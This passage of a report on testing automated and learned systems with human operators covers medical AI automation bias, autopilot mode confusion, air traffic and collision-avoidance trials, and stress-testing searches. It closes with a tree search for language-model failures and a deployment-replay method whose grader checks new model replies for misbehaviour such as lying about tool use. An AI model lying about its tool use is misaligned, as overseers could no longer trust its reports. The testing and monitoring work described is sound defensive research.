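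This forecast assumes that operators will respond to larger errors as they did to smaller ones, but they may not, because a large error can be easier to see. The intensive care physicians stopped most of the extreme doses, and a nurse who would believe a 20% risk might dismiss a 0% risk for a patient visibly struggling to breathe. Performance would then improve where the forecast shows a collapse. It could also fall faster than forecast, for example if harder cases left no time to check the AI. Estimating performance between two tested levels is safer than extending the curve past the last one.

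The forecast also assumes that the scale measures what makes a case difficult. But a prediction that fits the most visible symptom may mislead people more than one that is equally far from the truth but contradicts everything on the screen. Ten cases are probably too few to detect such differences.

Even a perfect curve would describe only how operators respond to AI errors of each size. It would leave out how often the AI makes those errors and on which patients, so two models that endanger different patients could have the same curve.

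The method's developers accept part of this, writing in AI Frontiers that all tests miss vulnerabilities and that testers should concentrate on helping professionals notice and recover from failures. The curve is probably most useful for planning the next test. Testers have good reason to add cases between two levels where the curve drops steeply. Even a smooth curve is weak evidence about conditions no operator has faced.

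### How far the nursing results apply to nurses at work

Nearly all the participants in the nursing study were students, and experts may rely less on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. It found much weaker evidence of this bias when domain experts did tasks from their own work, and all four studies that found no automation bias had such participants. In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that more experienced professionals relied less on the AI.

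Experience did not fully protect the radiologists from the AI's mistakes. According to AI Frontiers, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from such mistakes. The 12 licensed nurses were too few to show whether experience protects nurses. Misleading predictions would probably also harm experienced nurses' judgement, though perhaps by less than 100%.

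The cases were also static. Participants could not examine the patient, check again half an hour later, or ask a colleague, which is how a ward often catches errors. In the intensive care simulation, physicians asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw the AI's recommendation and in 57% after they saw an unsafe one. A test without these options may overstate the harm from wrong AI advice.

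On the other hand, a nurse at work has other patients and less time for each decision. *Stuck on Suggestions* found more reliance on AI under time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Static cases without time pressure may therefore understate the harm on a busy ward, and this bias may not cancel out the opposite one.

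The testers also decided how often the AI would be wrong. The advice was misleading in 12 of 40 radiology cases, five of 24 dermatology cases and two of six intensive care cases. Participants who see that many errors are likely to stay alert. If a deployed system were wrong only once in 500 cases, operators would see far fewer errors but could be more likely to accept each one than participants were in the experiments.

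### A live model or a stand-in

The intensive care experiment used a script in place of the AI, which let the researchers present 76 unsafe recommendations in 228 trials. A live model that gave unsafe advice 2% of the time would be expected to produce fewer than five, scattered over different patients. The script also let the researchers compare physicians who had received exactly the same advice. A script is therefore better than a live model for measuring how operators respond to a known kind of error, and testers can use one before the model exists.

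A script contains only errors that its writers have thought of, and they also have to check that these are errors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper to the intensive care study, reports that the researchers first tried out their cases on other doctors, as is usual, with 93% agreement on which recommendations were safe. This supports the ground truth, but participants are also likely to reject advice that nearly every doctor recognises as unsafe. A learned component's errors may be more plausible and therefore more dangerous.

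Wrong advice seems to mislead people even when it doesn't come from an AI or appear to. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whatever the label. A simple stand-in for the AI may therefore be enough to test how people handle a wrong answer.

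Simulating the AI is less suitable when the operator's actions affect what the AI does next. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a live model made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. A wrong suggestion could change the physician's questions, and the answers could then affect the model's later suggestions. A fixed script cannot reproduce this, and a hidden person improvising the AI's part would probably make different mistakes from the model's.

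Testers can also record a model's outputs on past cases, compare them with what happened to the patients, and show operators a selection of right and wrong outputs.

| What the operator sees | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted output | The response to a chosen error, under equal conditions for everyone | Errors the writers did not think of |
| Recorded output of the real model | The response to errors the model has actually made | Any effect of the operator on the model |
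| Live output | Timing, and how operator and model influence each other | Most rare errors, unless there are very many runs |

Recorded output suits a dashboard like the one in the nursing study, where the prediction does not depend on what the nurse does. For an assistant that takes part in a conversation, testers need at least some live sessions. They then have to determine whether outputs they did not choose were correct, which may require a panel of physicians to judge every suggestion afterwards. Such sessions may still not uncover faults that the developers did not know about, because an operator may accept a faulty output without anyone in the room noticing.

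## Can a test with operators find faults in the learned component itself?

When automation follows written rules, engineers can compare a surprise from a simulator session with those rules, and a computer can search the rules for more surprises of the same kind. Researchers did both with an airliner autopilot in the 1990s. Testers need other methods for a learned component because it has no such rules to check.

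### The level-off that the captain cancelled

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators of two related airliners, the DC-9 and the MD-88. The researchers saw five cases in which an aircraft missed its assigned altitude. Everett Palmer described one of them in 1995, and Rushby (2002) retells it in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

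The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, for example at a set vertical speed or at whatever rate keeps a set airspeed. The autopilot ends the climb at the selected altitude only if a separate setting, altitude capture, is armed. When the aircraft gets close to that altitude, the autopilot enters another pitch mode, labelled ALT CAP, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. At the same moment, it disarms altitude capture.

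The crew had levelled at 2,100 feet after a missed approach when controllers cleared them to 5,000. The captain set the new altitude, which armed altitude capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to the airspeed mode. Three seconds later, the autopilot automatically changed to altitude capture mode (ALT CAP). A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode. Altitude capture was no longer armed, so the autopilot would have climbed indefinitely.

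As the aircraft climbed past its target altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with a voice warning sounding. He was wrong about the arming, because the altitude capture had armed and then disarmed. The only sign of the disarming was an empty window on the display where ALT had been, and nobody can read a display in a tenth of a second. If he had turned the wheel a moment earlier, the aircraft would have levelled off normally.

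### Trying every sequence of events

Rushby modeled both the autopilot and a pilot's beliefs about it as state machines, which are lists of possible states with rules for moving between them. He then used a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of events, to look for points where the pilot's beliefs don't match the autopilot's state.

His autopilot has two variables, the pitch mode (one of four values) and whether altitude capture is armed. The pilot's belief has only one, whether the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. In this simple mental model, the capture stays armed until the aircraft arrives or the pilot switches it off. There are six events. The pilot can select one of three pitch modes or press the capture button, and the aircraft can approach the altitude or reach it. After every event, the program checks that

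believed capture = (capture armed or pitch mode is ALT CAP).

The program found a violation in 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft level off? | What the pilot believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the climb | Vertical speed | No | No | It will not |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | It will |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | It will |
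| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | It will |

This is the captain's surprise without the speeds, climb rates and exact altitudes, which Rushby left out because the mode changes in his model do not depend on them.

Rushby already knew what had happened in the simulator, so finding it again was a modest test of the method, and his search for a remedy is better evidence. Leveson and Palmer had examined the same autopilot by hand and suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft holds its new altitude. When Rushby put this change into his model, the program found a surprise they had not reported, in which a pilot who pressed altitude hold during the climb would disarm the capture without expecting to. He corrected this, and the program found another surprise, in which pressing the capture button a second time during ALT CAP would disarm the capture but the aircraft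 would still level off.

Rushby then made the model ignore the button in that mode, and the program found no more disagreements. The final model could reach only seven states, and the program checked all 41 combinations of state and event (six events in each state, less the one in which the button does nothing). No number of simulator flights could give the same assurance, although this assurance covers only the model.

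He also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that randomly reverses the pilot's belief, which produced many disagreements. When he added a light that shows whether the capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action, none of the pilot's actions led to a surprise. Designers can compare displays in a model in minutes, but the results apply only if real pilots look at the displays.

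Rushby argues that searching a simplified model completely usually finds more problems than testing part of the real system. His evidence comes from computer hardware and communication protocols, so the claim may not hold as well for cockpits. He wants the method to supplement tests with operators, because it cannot detect problems caused by excessive demands on attention. He also says he does not know whether his model matches the real MD-88. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined model checking with a computer simulation that includes a simulated pilot, to find potential surprises early in design.

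### Why this comparison does not carry over

*Pilot autopilot interaction*, another formal analysis, assumes that the machine's behaviour and the specification of its task are "given, valid, and correct", but engineers have no complete specification for a learned component.

Engineers also lose the simplification that made Rushby's search short. He could replace thousands of possible altitudes with the single event "near" because the autopilot's rule treats them all alike. If engineers did the same for a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, replacing every image with "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", the model would contain a detector that is always right, so it would leave out the faults they were looking for. If they kept the images, the number of possible inputs would have more than 362,000 digits, even for a small colour picture with 150,528 values, each at one of 256 levels.

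The program also needs a condition to check, so a faster computer would not solve the problem. Rushby's condition fits on one line, but a condition for the pedestrian detector would have to define what makes an image contain a pedestrian, which nobody can write down. For some small networks, such programs can prove narrower statements that people can write down, for instance that slight changes to a particular input never change the output.

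The method still works for the written rules around a learned component. In the climb predictor example, a network signals that a climb will become unsustainable, and ordinary rules then change the mode. Engineers can let this signal occur at any moment in the model, just as Rushby let his events occur even in orders that physics rules out. If the pilot's belief about the mode always matches the actual mode under arbitrary signals, it will also match under the real network's signals. Such a search might reveal that a signal just before a pilot's input leaves the aircraft in an unexpected mode, as on the MD-88, but it would not reveal that the network signals too late on hot days. To find that fault, somebody or something has to judge the network's output, and an operator in a simulator could do this.

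### Four possible outcomes

Surprise and error are separate facts about an output, so testers need to record both.

| | Operator surprised | Operator not surprised |
|---|---|---|
| **Output wrong** | Exposes a fault, if the testers investigate the surprise | Hides a fault, unless the testers check the output against ground truth |
| **Output right** | Shows a gap in the operator's mental model | Shows neither a fault nor a gap |

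Suppose the climb predictor changes mode during a climb that the aircraft could have sustained. A pilot who expected the climb to continue will ask why it stopped, which gives the engineers a fault to investigate. But if the aircraft is heavy and the change seems sensible, the pilot won't question it, and the testers will find the error only if they calculate whether the aircraft could have kept climbing.

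A correct mode change can also surprise the pilot, for example if the airspeed still looks healthy. The pilot may report a malfunction, and engineers who believe the report may make the network worse by retraining it to wait longer before changing mode. A surprise is therefore a reason to check the output, but it does not show that the output is wrong.

Operators' surprise can narrow the search for faults, but it can also miss some. Suppose that 20 of a component's 1,000 outputs in a test are wrong, and that half of the wrong outputs and 3% of the right ones surprise the operators. About 39 outputs will then cause surprise, and ten of those will be wrong. Experts who investigate only these have far less work than if they checked all 1,000, but they will miss the other ten wrong outputs, which are among the 961 that surprised no one. If the testers also check 100 of those 961 at random, they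 have about two chances in three of finding at least one of the ten.

### What people add to the search for faults

Operators produce inputs that script writers would not think of. A test script for the MD-88 might well include a change of vertical speed during a climb, but probably not one a tenth of a second after the autopilot enters ALT CAP. The captain happened to make the change at that moment. Operators also mumble, change their minds and press a button again when nothing seems to happen, and any of these can produce inputs outside a learned component's training data.

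Operators can also recognise nonsensical output without a written rule. A pilot who is ordered to descend while hovering just above a rooftop knows that something is wrong. To do this, operators need independent information, such as a view of the roof.

Finally, an operator and a model can influence each other, as in the simulated consultations with a live diagnostic model. A pilot who turns in response to advice changes the positions the model uses for its next advice. A simulated pilot could respond to advice too, but only in ways that somebody had programmed or trained it to.

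The objections are serious, especially for components that already work well, because finding rare faults takes an impractical number of runs. If a wrong output occurs once in 10,000 encounters and surprises the operator half the time, testers need about 60,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such surprise. They could force the fault to occur if they knew what triggered it, but then they would already have found it.

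Plausible errors are even harder to find, because more runs do not make them easier to recognise. In the nursing study, participants did not reliably notice misleading predictions. Operators are therefore best at catching absurd errors, which developers are also more likely to catch without their help.

Simulated sensor data can make a learned component behave differently than it would in an aircraft, which is rarely a problem with written rules. A rule that uses altitude responds the same way in both, because 4,500 feet is the same number in each. A vision network responds to details of the image, and a computer-drawn runway differs from a photograph in many small ways, so the network may fail on the drawing and work on the real runway, or the reverse. Engineers need to reproduce such a fault with real images before they fix it. The difference between simulation and reality is usually smaller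 for a component that receives only positions and speeds, though real sensors still add noise, delays and gaps.

### MAHALO: controllers judge learned advice

MAHALO, a European research project, gave air traffic controllers advice from machine-learned models on how to keep aircraft apart. Westin, Borst and colleagues ran the trials in Italy and Sweden with 34 controllers, 32 of whom provided usable data (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*).

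The controllers first solved 36 simulated conflicts by themselves, six situations repeated six times each. In every conflict, two aircraft at the same altitude were on course to meet. The researchers used the solutions to train a neural network that received a small diagram of the situation and chose which aircraft to turn and by how much. Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned and received advice of three kinds:

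- personal advice, meant to match the controller's own solutions
- group advice, from a network trained on the solutions of all the controllers together
- optimised advice, which ignored the controllers' habits

To produce the optimised advice, a program learned by trial and error to adjust an existing conflict-avoidance algorithm. It mainly changed how far apart the algorithm kept the aircraft and how early the algorithm acted. The algorithm's rules still determined the turn.

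The researchers found the most obvious fault in a learned component before any controller saw the advice. When they checked how well the personal networks learned, they found that the networks had too little data to learn reliably, so they replaced them with synthetic models based on patterns in each controller's solutions. This check required controllers' data but no test with controllers.

In the main experiment, the researchers measured whether controllers accepted or changed the advice, how long they took, and how they rated it. These are all human responses, but the ratings also pointed to a fault in the personal models, whose only purpose was to match their controllers' solutions. In the first Italian scenario, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solutions than the personal advice. The difference was significant when the display gave the least explanation.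 Controllers also changed the optimised advice less. The separation they achieved differed from it by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for the personal advice.

The cause is less clear. The models may have been poor, or the controllers may not have had stable preferences to copy. Westin and colleagues had only six solutions per situation from each controller, and most controllers varied their choice of aircraft, direction of turn and separation. An earlier project, MUFASA, avoided this ambiguity by showing 16 controllers disguised replays of their own solutions. They accepted the replays more often than other advice and responded to them faster. Rejecting a replay shows inconsistency in the controller, not a fault in a model.

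In the Swedish trial, the optimised advice aimed to keep aircraft about 10.5 nautical miles apart, compared with 6.6 to 7.7 in Italy, because the researchers had given the learning program different options. In one scenario, the Swedish controllers agreed with this advice significantly less than with the other two kinds, and often changed it. The advice was cautious, since the usual minimum under radar control between airports is five nautical miles. It may still have been faulty, because the program was also supposed to keep detours short. Measuring the extra distance flown would be a better way to check this than asking controllers.

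The researchers expected controllers to respond better to advice when given more information about it. They found no such general effect, and in some cases agreement fell, probably because controllers could now see the intended separation and compare it with their own preference. This is disappointing for anyone who wants controllers to accept advice, but encouraging for testers looking for faults, because they can investigate a disagreement that the controller can see.

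*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) presents guidelines drawn from the project, including a grid that resembles the four outcomes above. The grid records whether the AI is doing "the right thing" or "a strange thing", and whether the controller understands why. But "right" here means that the advice matches the way the controller works, so the grid would not show an error in advice that matches a bad habit. The guidelines partly address this by recommending that developers also evaluate personalised systems against performance targets.

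MAHALO therefore mostly measured human responses. It was poorly suited to finding unknown triggers because the 576 runs in the main experiment contained only two conflicts, each repeated nine times by each of the 32 controllers. Controllers wanted to inspect the proposed solutions before acting on them, according to *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. Operators who want to do this are more likely to notice any fault a test contains.

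### ACAS X: pilots refuse a computer-optimised order

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of an impending collision and tell them how to avoid it. It succeeds TCAS II, whose hand-written logic is so complicated that only "a small set of people" really understand it, according to an expert quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. For ACAS X, engineers assign penalties to undesirable events, such as collisions and unnecessary alerts, and a computer calculates the advice with the lowest expected penalty. The computer optimises rather than learns from examples, but as with a learned component, no engineer wrote down the response to each situation. A mistake in the penalties can produce bad advice even if the calculation is correct.

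The engineers first optimised the system for safety and few alerts. Holland (2013) reports that they then spent 15 months adjusting it to also suit pilots and air traffic operations. The adjusted system had 59% less collision risk and 59% fewer alerts than TCAS. The need for this adjustment suggests that the original optimisation objective left out things that matter to the system's users.

NASA has tested several versions with pilots. *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation of ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, which pilots fly from a control station. The system can order a climb or descent, a turn, or both. The researchers kept the scenarios as close as possible to those of a 2016 study of another system to compare the results.

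Rorie, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu*, found that pilots consistently responded to an initial order within the required five seconds. But compliance dropped substantially when the system changed the target heading during a turn. The pilots may, for example, have missed the change on the display, or seen it and preferred to finish the first turn. This human response would also be a problem for the logic if the optimisation had assumed that pilots follow every update, because the system would then be planning for a turn that nobody was flying. Tests with a simulated pilot who always obeys would not reveal this problem.

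Tests of ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters and similar aircraft, provide the best evidence that operators can expose a fault in optimised logic. Rorie (2023) reports that pilots failed to comply fully with 10% to 18% of orders in most conditions. The exception was a rate of 40% in a hover scenario with the system in its detect-and-avoid configuration, which also helps pilots keep a safe distance before a collision threatens. The rate was higher because the system ordered pilots to descend when they were already low.

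These orders may have been the best way to avoid the other aircraft if one ignores the ground, but the pilots took the ground into account. Whether or not the orders surprised them, their refusals drew attention to unsuitable output, and the testers could count those refusals. Ratings alone would have been less informative. In slides on the ACAS Xr tests, Smith and Rorie report that pilots considered the system effective, acceptable and useful in both configurations, but conclude that the hover and approach scenarios need more development. They recommend refining the alerts near airports and investigating when the system should tell pilots to level off. The results also helped to prepare flight tests with real helicopters in 2023.

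Engineers could probably have found this fault without the pilots. TCAS is designed to withhold its orders at low altitude, so engineers already knew about the hazard, and a program could have searched simulated encounters for orders to descend close to the ground. But the program could not have measured how often pilots would disobey, or shown that they fail to comply fully with at least one order in ten even in less awkward situations.

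### AIRHILT: a testbed that has yet to test people

The learned components in the Italian and Swedish trials received diagrams drawn from aircraft positions. A system that uses radio calls and camera images of a runway is harder to test, because the simulation has to produce convincing sound and images. Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues (2025) built *AIRHILT*, an openly available testbed for such systems that combines simulated radio calls, camera images and aircraft positions, and allows pilots and controllers to take part. Its scenarios include vehicles and animals on the runway, aircraft on converging paths, and intruding aircraft that do not transmit their position.

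They demonstrated it with an assistant that warns of runway conflicts. One learned component transcribes the radio calls and another detects aircraft, trucks and birds in the images. Written rules then determine whether to issue a warning, and a language model can rephrase the warning. In one scenario, a controller clears an aircraft to land on runway 01, the pilot repeats the instruction as runway 19, and the controller answers "roger". The controller then clears another aircraft to take off from runway 01.

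Garib and colleagues ran each type of runway conflict ten times with varying visibility and radio noise. On average, the first warning came 7.7 seconds after the conflict began. An aircraft landing at 140 knots covers about 550 metres in that time. Speech recognition alone took 5.9 seconds, and image processing took 0.4 seconds. The vision component typically made its first detection at about 125 metres, a distance the same aircraft would cover in less than two seconds.

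These findings about the components are useful, but the published evaluation did not depend on operators. The researchers have not yet run controlled studies with pilots or controllers, so they have no results on workload, awareness or acceptance. Scripted radio calls and timestamps were enough to reveal the delays. The testbed also records the true position of every object in the image, so testers can count missed and false detections without needing an operator to be surprised by them.

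Because the images are simulated, it is hard to tell why the detection distance was short. The network may have a weakness, or the simulated aircraft may look unlike the ones in its training data. Garib and colleagues name the difference between simulated and real images as a limitation, particularly for vision. Adding pilots would not resolve this, because they would see the same simulated images as the network. They could show whether a warning after 7.7 seconds is still useful, and they might misunderstand or repeat radio calls in ways that the script does not include.

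### The US Navy's drone boats

Two mishaps in the US Navy's tests of unmanned boats look at first like failures of machine learning. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat stalled during a test off California that July, and that a second boat hit it and flew over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software problem. Some weeks earlier, an unmanned boat had suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water.

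Reuters attributed both events to software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. It did not identify a learned component as the cause. Autonomy software may contain learned parts, for example to recognise other vessels, but conventional code can also send an engine command at the wrong time.

The towing accident resembles the mode problems in cockpits. The crew presumably expected a boat under tow to keep its engines idle, but it could still accept a command to accelerate. Engineers could look for this mismatch with a model like Rushby's, if they included towing as a state and let commands arrive late or out of order. A simulation with the towing crew could also show whether they knew how to check that the engines were disabled. The simulation would need the real control software and a simulated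 radio link that fails in realistic ways, because with a perfect link the crew might see nothing unusual however long they practised.

For the collision, testers could have stopped one simulated boat without warning and observed what the other boat and its operators did. If the second boat had failed to detect the stopped one, the fault might have been in a learned component, which engineers would have had to check with real sensor data. If it had detected the stopped boat but never received or carried out a command to stop, retraining the detector would not have fixed the problem.

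### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Waymo explained on its blog a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

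Waymo's cars rely heavily on learned components, and one of these may have contributed to the decision to ask for help. But the company's account concerns a procedure it had introduced as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted to a larger fleet. Each request could have been reasonable. A remote operator helping one car in a simulator would have seen a dark traffic light and confirmed that the car could go, with no reason to be surprised. In terms of the four outcomes, the output was acceptable and the operator expected it, but the service as a whole failed.

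This can happen quickly. Suppose 40 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 80 a minute. On a normal day, 20 requests arrive each minute and cars hardly wait. If a power cut raises the number to 100 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach a person.

Testers could have found this problem without the learned driving software by sending scripted requests to a room of real remote staff, raising the rate until a queue formed, and measuring how long each answer took under pressure. The test needs real staff because the 30 seconds in the calculation is a guess until somebody measures it, and because tired or hurried people may start to approve requests without looking properly. To set a realistic peak, the testers would have needed to consider an event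 that affects hundreds of cars at once and estimate how often the cars ask for help at dark junctions. They could have made that estimate by running the driving software through many simulated junctions without human operators.

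## How can automated search supply the situations that operators are then tested on?

A computer can run a learned component through thousands of simulated situations in the time a pilot takes to fly one, but it cannot determine which of the component's failures a person would notice. Testers can therefore use software to search a simulator for situations in which the component fails. They then group these failures, discard the unrealistic ones, and present a sample of the rest to operators without warning. This exposes operators to rare faults that they would otherwise need tens of thousands of encounters to come across by chance.

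### From a search to a simulator session

One example is the climb predictor, the network that must signal at least ten seconds before the aircraft reaches its lower speed limit. The results in this example are invented.

The testers first define a failure, which here is a signal that comes less than ten seconds before the limit or not at all. They don't need a complete specification for this, because a program can let the simulated climb continue and check afterwards whether the signal came in time.

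Next, they list what can vary, such as the aircraft's weight, the air temperature, the wind at each height and the climb rate the pilot selects. They use flight records to estimate how likely each value is. The search then runs 200,000 simulated climbs and returns 400 failures. In 230 of them, the wind reverses every second or the weather is otherwise impossible, so the testers discard these. The other 170 fall into three groups:

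| What happens in the climb | Failures found | Likely reason for the late signal |
|---|---|---|
| A heavy aircraft climbs into warmer air | 90 | Thrust falls faster than on most of the training flights |
| The headwind weakens with height | 60 | Airspeed falls although thrust and climb rate look normal |
| The pilot raises the selected climb rate late in the climb | 20 | The training data contain few such changes |

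The counts depend partly on which situations the search covered, so they do not show which group will be most common in service. Before involving any pilots, engineers also run the network on recorded flights that resemble each group, to check whether the simulator caused the failures.

Finally, 24 pilots each fly a series of climbs. The network works properly on most of them, including some in warm air, so that pilots don't learn to expect trouble in warm air. On one climb, the signal comes too late. Each group of failures is tested on eight pilots. Because every pilot meets the trigger, a surprise that affects half of all pilots will almost certainly appear in at least one of the eight.

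Suppose seven of the eight pilots act in time when the headwind weakens, because the airspeed drops abruptly, but only two do when the aircraft climbs into warmer air and the speed falls slowly. The network fails in both situations, but the slow loss of speed is more dangerous because pilots rarely catch it. The search could not have revealed this difference, but without it the pilots would probably never have met either failure.

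### How a search finds likely failures

When a component seldom fails, most random trials end without a failure. A search for any failure can turn up uninformative ones, because failures are easy to produce under strange enough conditions. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. No driver or software could avoid that collision, so testers learn little about the system from it. The paper's method therefore looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

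Adaptive stress testing treats the simulator as a decision problem. At each step, the search program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and the simulator calculates what happens next. The program receives a reward and learns over many runs which choices lead to a higher total. If s is the state of the simulator and x the disturbance, the reward R(s, x) is

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in failure
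- −d if the run ends without a failure
- log p(x | s) at every step before the end

Here d measures how far the run was from failing. In the climb example, it could be how many seconds before its deadline the signal came. A signal 11 seconds before the speed limit then earns the program a penalty of 1 point, and a signal 30 seconds before it earns a penalty of 20, so the program can measure its progress toward a failure before it has found one.

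The term p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program favours sequences that are likely as a whole. Ten gusts, each with a probability of one half, together contribute 10 × ln(0.5), or about −6.9, to the score. A single gust with a probability of one in a million contributes −13.8. If both sequences make the network fail, the ten ordinary gusts score higher. The bonus for a failure has to be large enough that reaching one always scores higher than staying in likely conditions.

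Lee and colleagues used a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices tried so far. The program returns to branches that have led to high rewards, but adds a bonus for branches it has seldom visited so that it does not focus too early on one kind of failure. The search found more failures than random sampling did with the same computing time on a laptop.

The program can test a system without information about its internal workings, which makes the method suitable for neural networks. It also does not need to set each disturbance directly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes an aviation simulator with so many models of sensors, aircraft and pilots that the search controls only the seeds of the simulator's random number generators. The same seeds reproduce the same run, so testers can replay every failure exactly.

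### Near collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system whose advice comes from computer optimisation. The failure they searched for was a near collision, defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With two aircraft, the program simulated 2,000 encounters from each of 100 starting positions and found a near collision from 18 of those positions. With three aircraft, it found one from 25 of 100 starting positions.

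These figures are not collision rates, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to conflict and the program then steered the aircraft towards failure. The 82 searches that found nothing are inconclusive, because in each case either no near collision was possible from the starting position or the program missed one.

The researchers grouped the failures by hand. In one group, two aircraft crossed in altitude after the system issued its first order but before the pilots responded, so the aircraft ordered to climb started from below the other one. In another, a pilot flew in the opposite direction to the order before complying, which Lee and colleagues consider very rare in practice. They say the same of pilots who suddenly climb or dive towards another aircraft. The simulator made such manoeuvres look more likely than they are because it did not model the effect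 of the traffic alert that real pilots receive before the first order. People who sort failures by realism therefore need to know what the simulator leaves out.

The program found encounters in which three aircraft all received conflicting messages and an order to fly at the same climb rate. They drew closer together without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, which comes from coordinating aircraft in pairs. This is some evidence that the search finds real faults, although finding a previously unknown fault would have been stronger evidence.

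The researchers also ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the program for encounters that went wrong in one but not in the other. The program searched from 2,700 starting positions and found 28 near collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with the older TCAS, and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. Developers could use the same comparison after retraining a network, to look for situations that the new version handles worse. Because the 28 near collisions came from only ten starting positions, many were probably variations on the same encounter. A tester who took 20 at random for pilots to fly might test only a few distinct situations.

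Since then, researchers have extended adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models, according to the survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a related tree search to find recurring failures in language models. Each point in its tree is a question or task the program has already given the model. The program builds new questions and tasks from those that have often led to failures and from those it has explored least. Recurring failures are more useful to testers than isolated ones because they provide several versions of a situation to show to different operators.

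### A computer model in the operator's place

The encounters with ACAS X depended on how pilots reacted, but no pilot could fly hundreds of thousands of them, so simulated pilots flew them instead. These obeyed every order perfectly, five seconds after the first order and three seconds after any later one. The real pilots in NASA's simulations did not comply as well, particularly when an order changed during a turn. At a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, a pilot who starts three seconds later than the simulated pilot ends up about 75 feet lower, which is most of the 100 feet that separate a near collision from a safe pass.

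More detailed models are designed to reproduce how people perceive and decide. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) used ACT-R, a program that draws on psychological theory to simulate human behaviour in cycles that typically last 50 milliseconds. They observed how a simulated driver responded to different inputs and derived a small state machine from the responses. A second program then calculated whether the car's automation could keep the car safe whatever the state machine did.

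A small state machine can omit behaviour that matters, so the method also tests the automation with the full ACT-R driver model. If the car becomes unsafe, the method uses the failed runs to improve the state machine. Hajnorouzi and colleagues had not yet applied this last step in their own driving example. Even with this step, the two models could agree and both be wrong about drivers, which only a comparison with real people would show.

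Gelman, Feigh and Rushby combined model checking with simulated human performance in 2013. In model checking, Rushby's model of the MD-88 covered every order of events but ignored their timing. A simulation covers far fewer sequences, but it can show whether a dangerous one could occur at realistic speeds and how long a pilot would have to react.

Testers should use a simulated pilot that is somewhat worse than the operators they expect. If the simulated pilot is too slow or careless, the search returns situations that real pilots handle easily. This wastes some simulator time, but testers will notice the mistake during the sessions. If the simulated pilot is too good, it rescues the aircraft in situations where a real pilot would not. The search then classifies these situations as safe, so real pilots are never tested on them.

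Testers could also adapt the comparison of ACAS X with TCAS by putting the same system into both simulators and changing only the pilot. The program would look for situations that end safely if the pilot reacts in five seconds but badly if the pilot takes 15. Sessions with real pilots are most informative in these situations because the outcome depends on how quickly the pilot reacts.

However good the model is, a real pilot's actions will soon make the flight differ from the one the search found. Testers can reproduce the found situation only up to the trigger, and after that the simulator must respond to the pilot.

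### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Developers of a chat assistant can take situations from records of how people used its predecessor. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one such method, called Deployment Simulation. A program takes a past conversation, with identifying details removed, and cuts it off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in its GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026.

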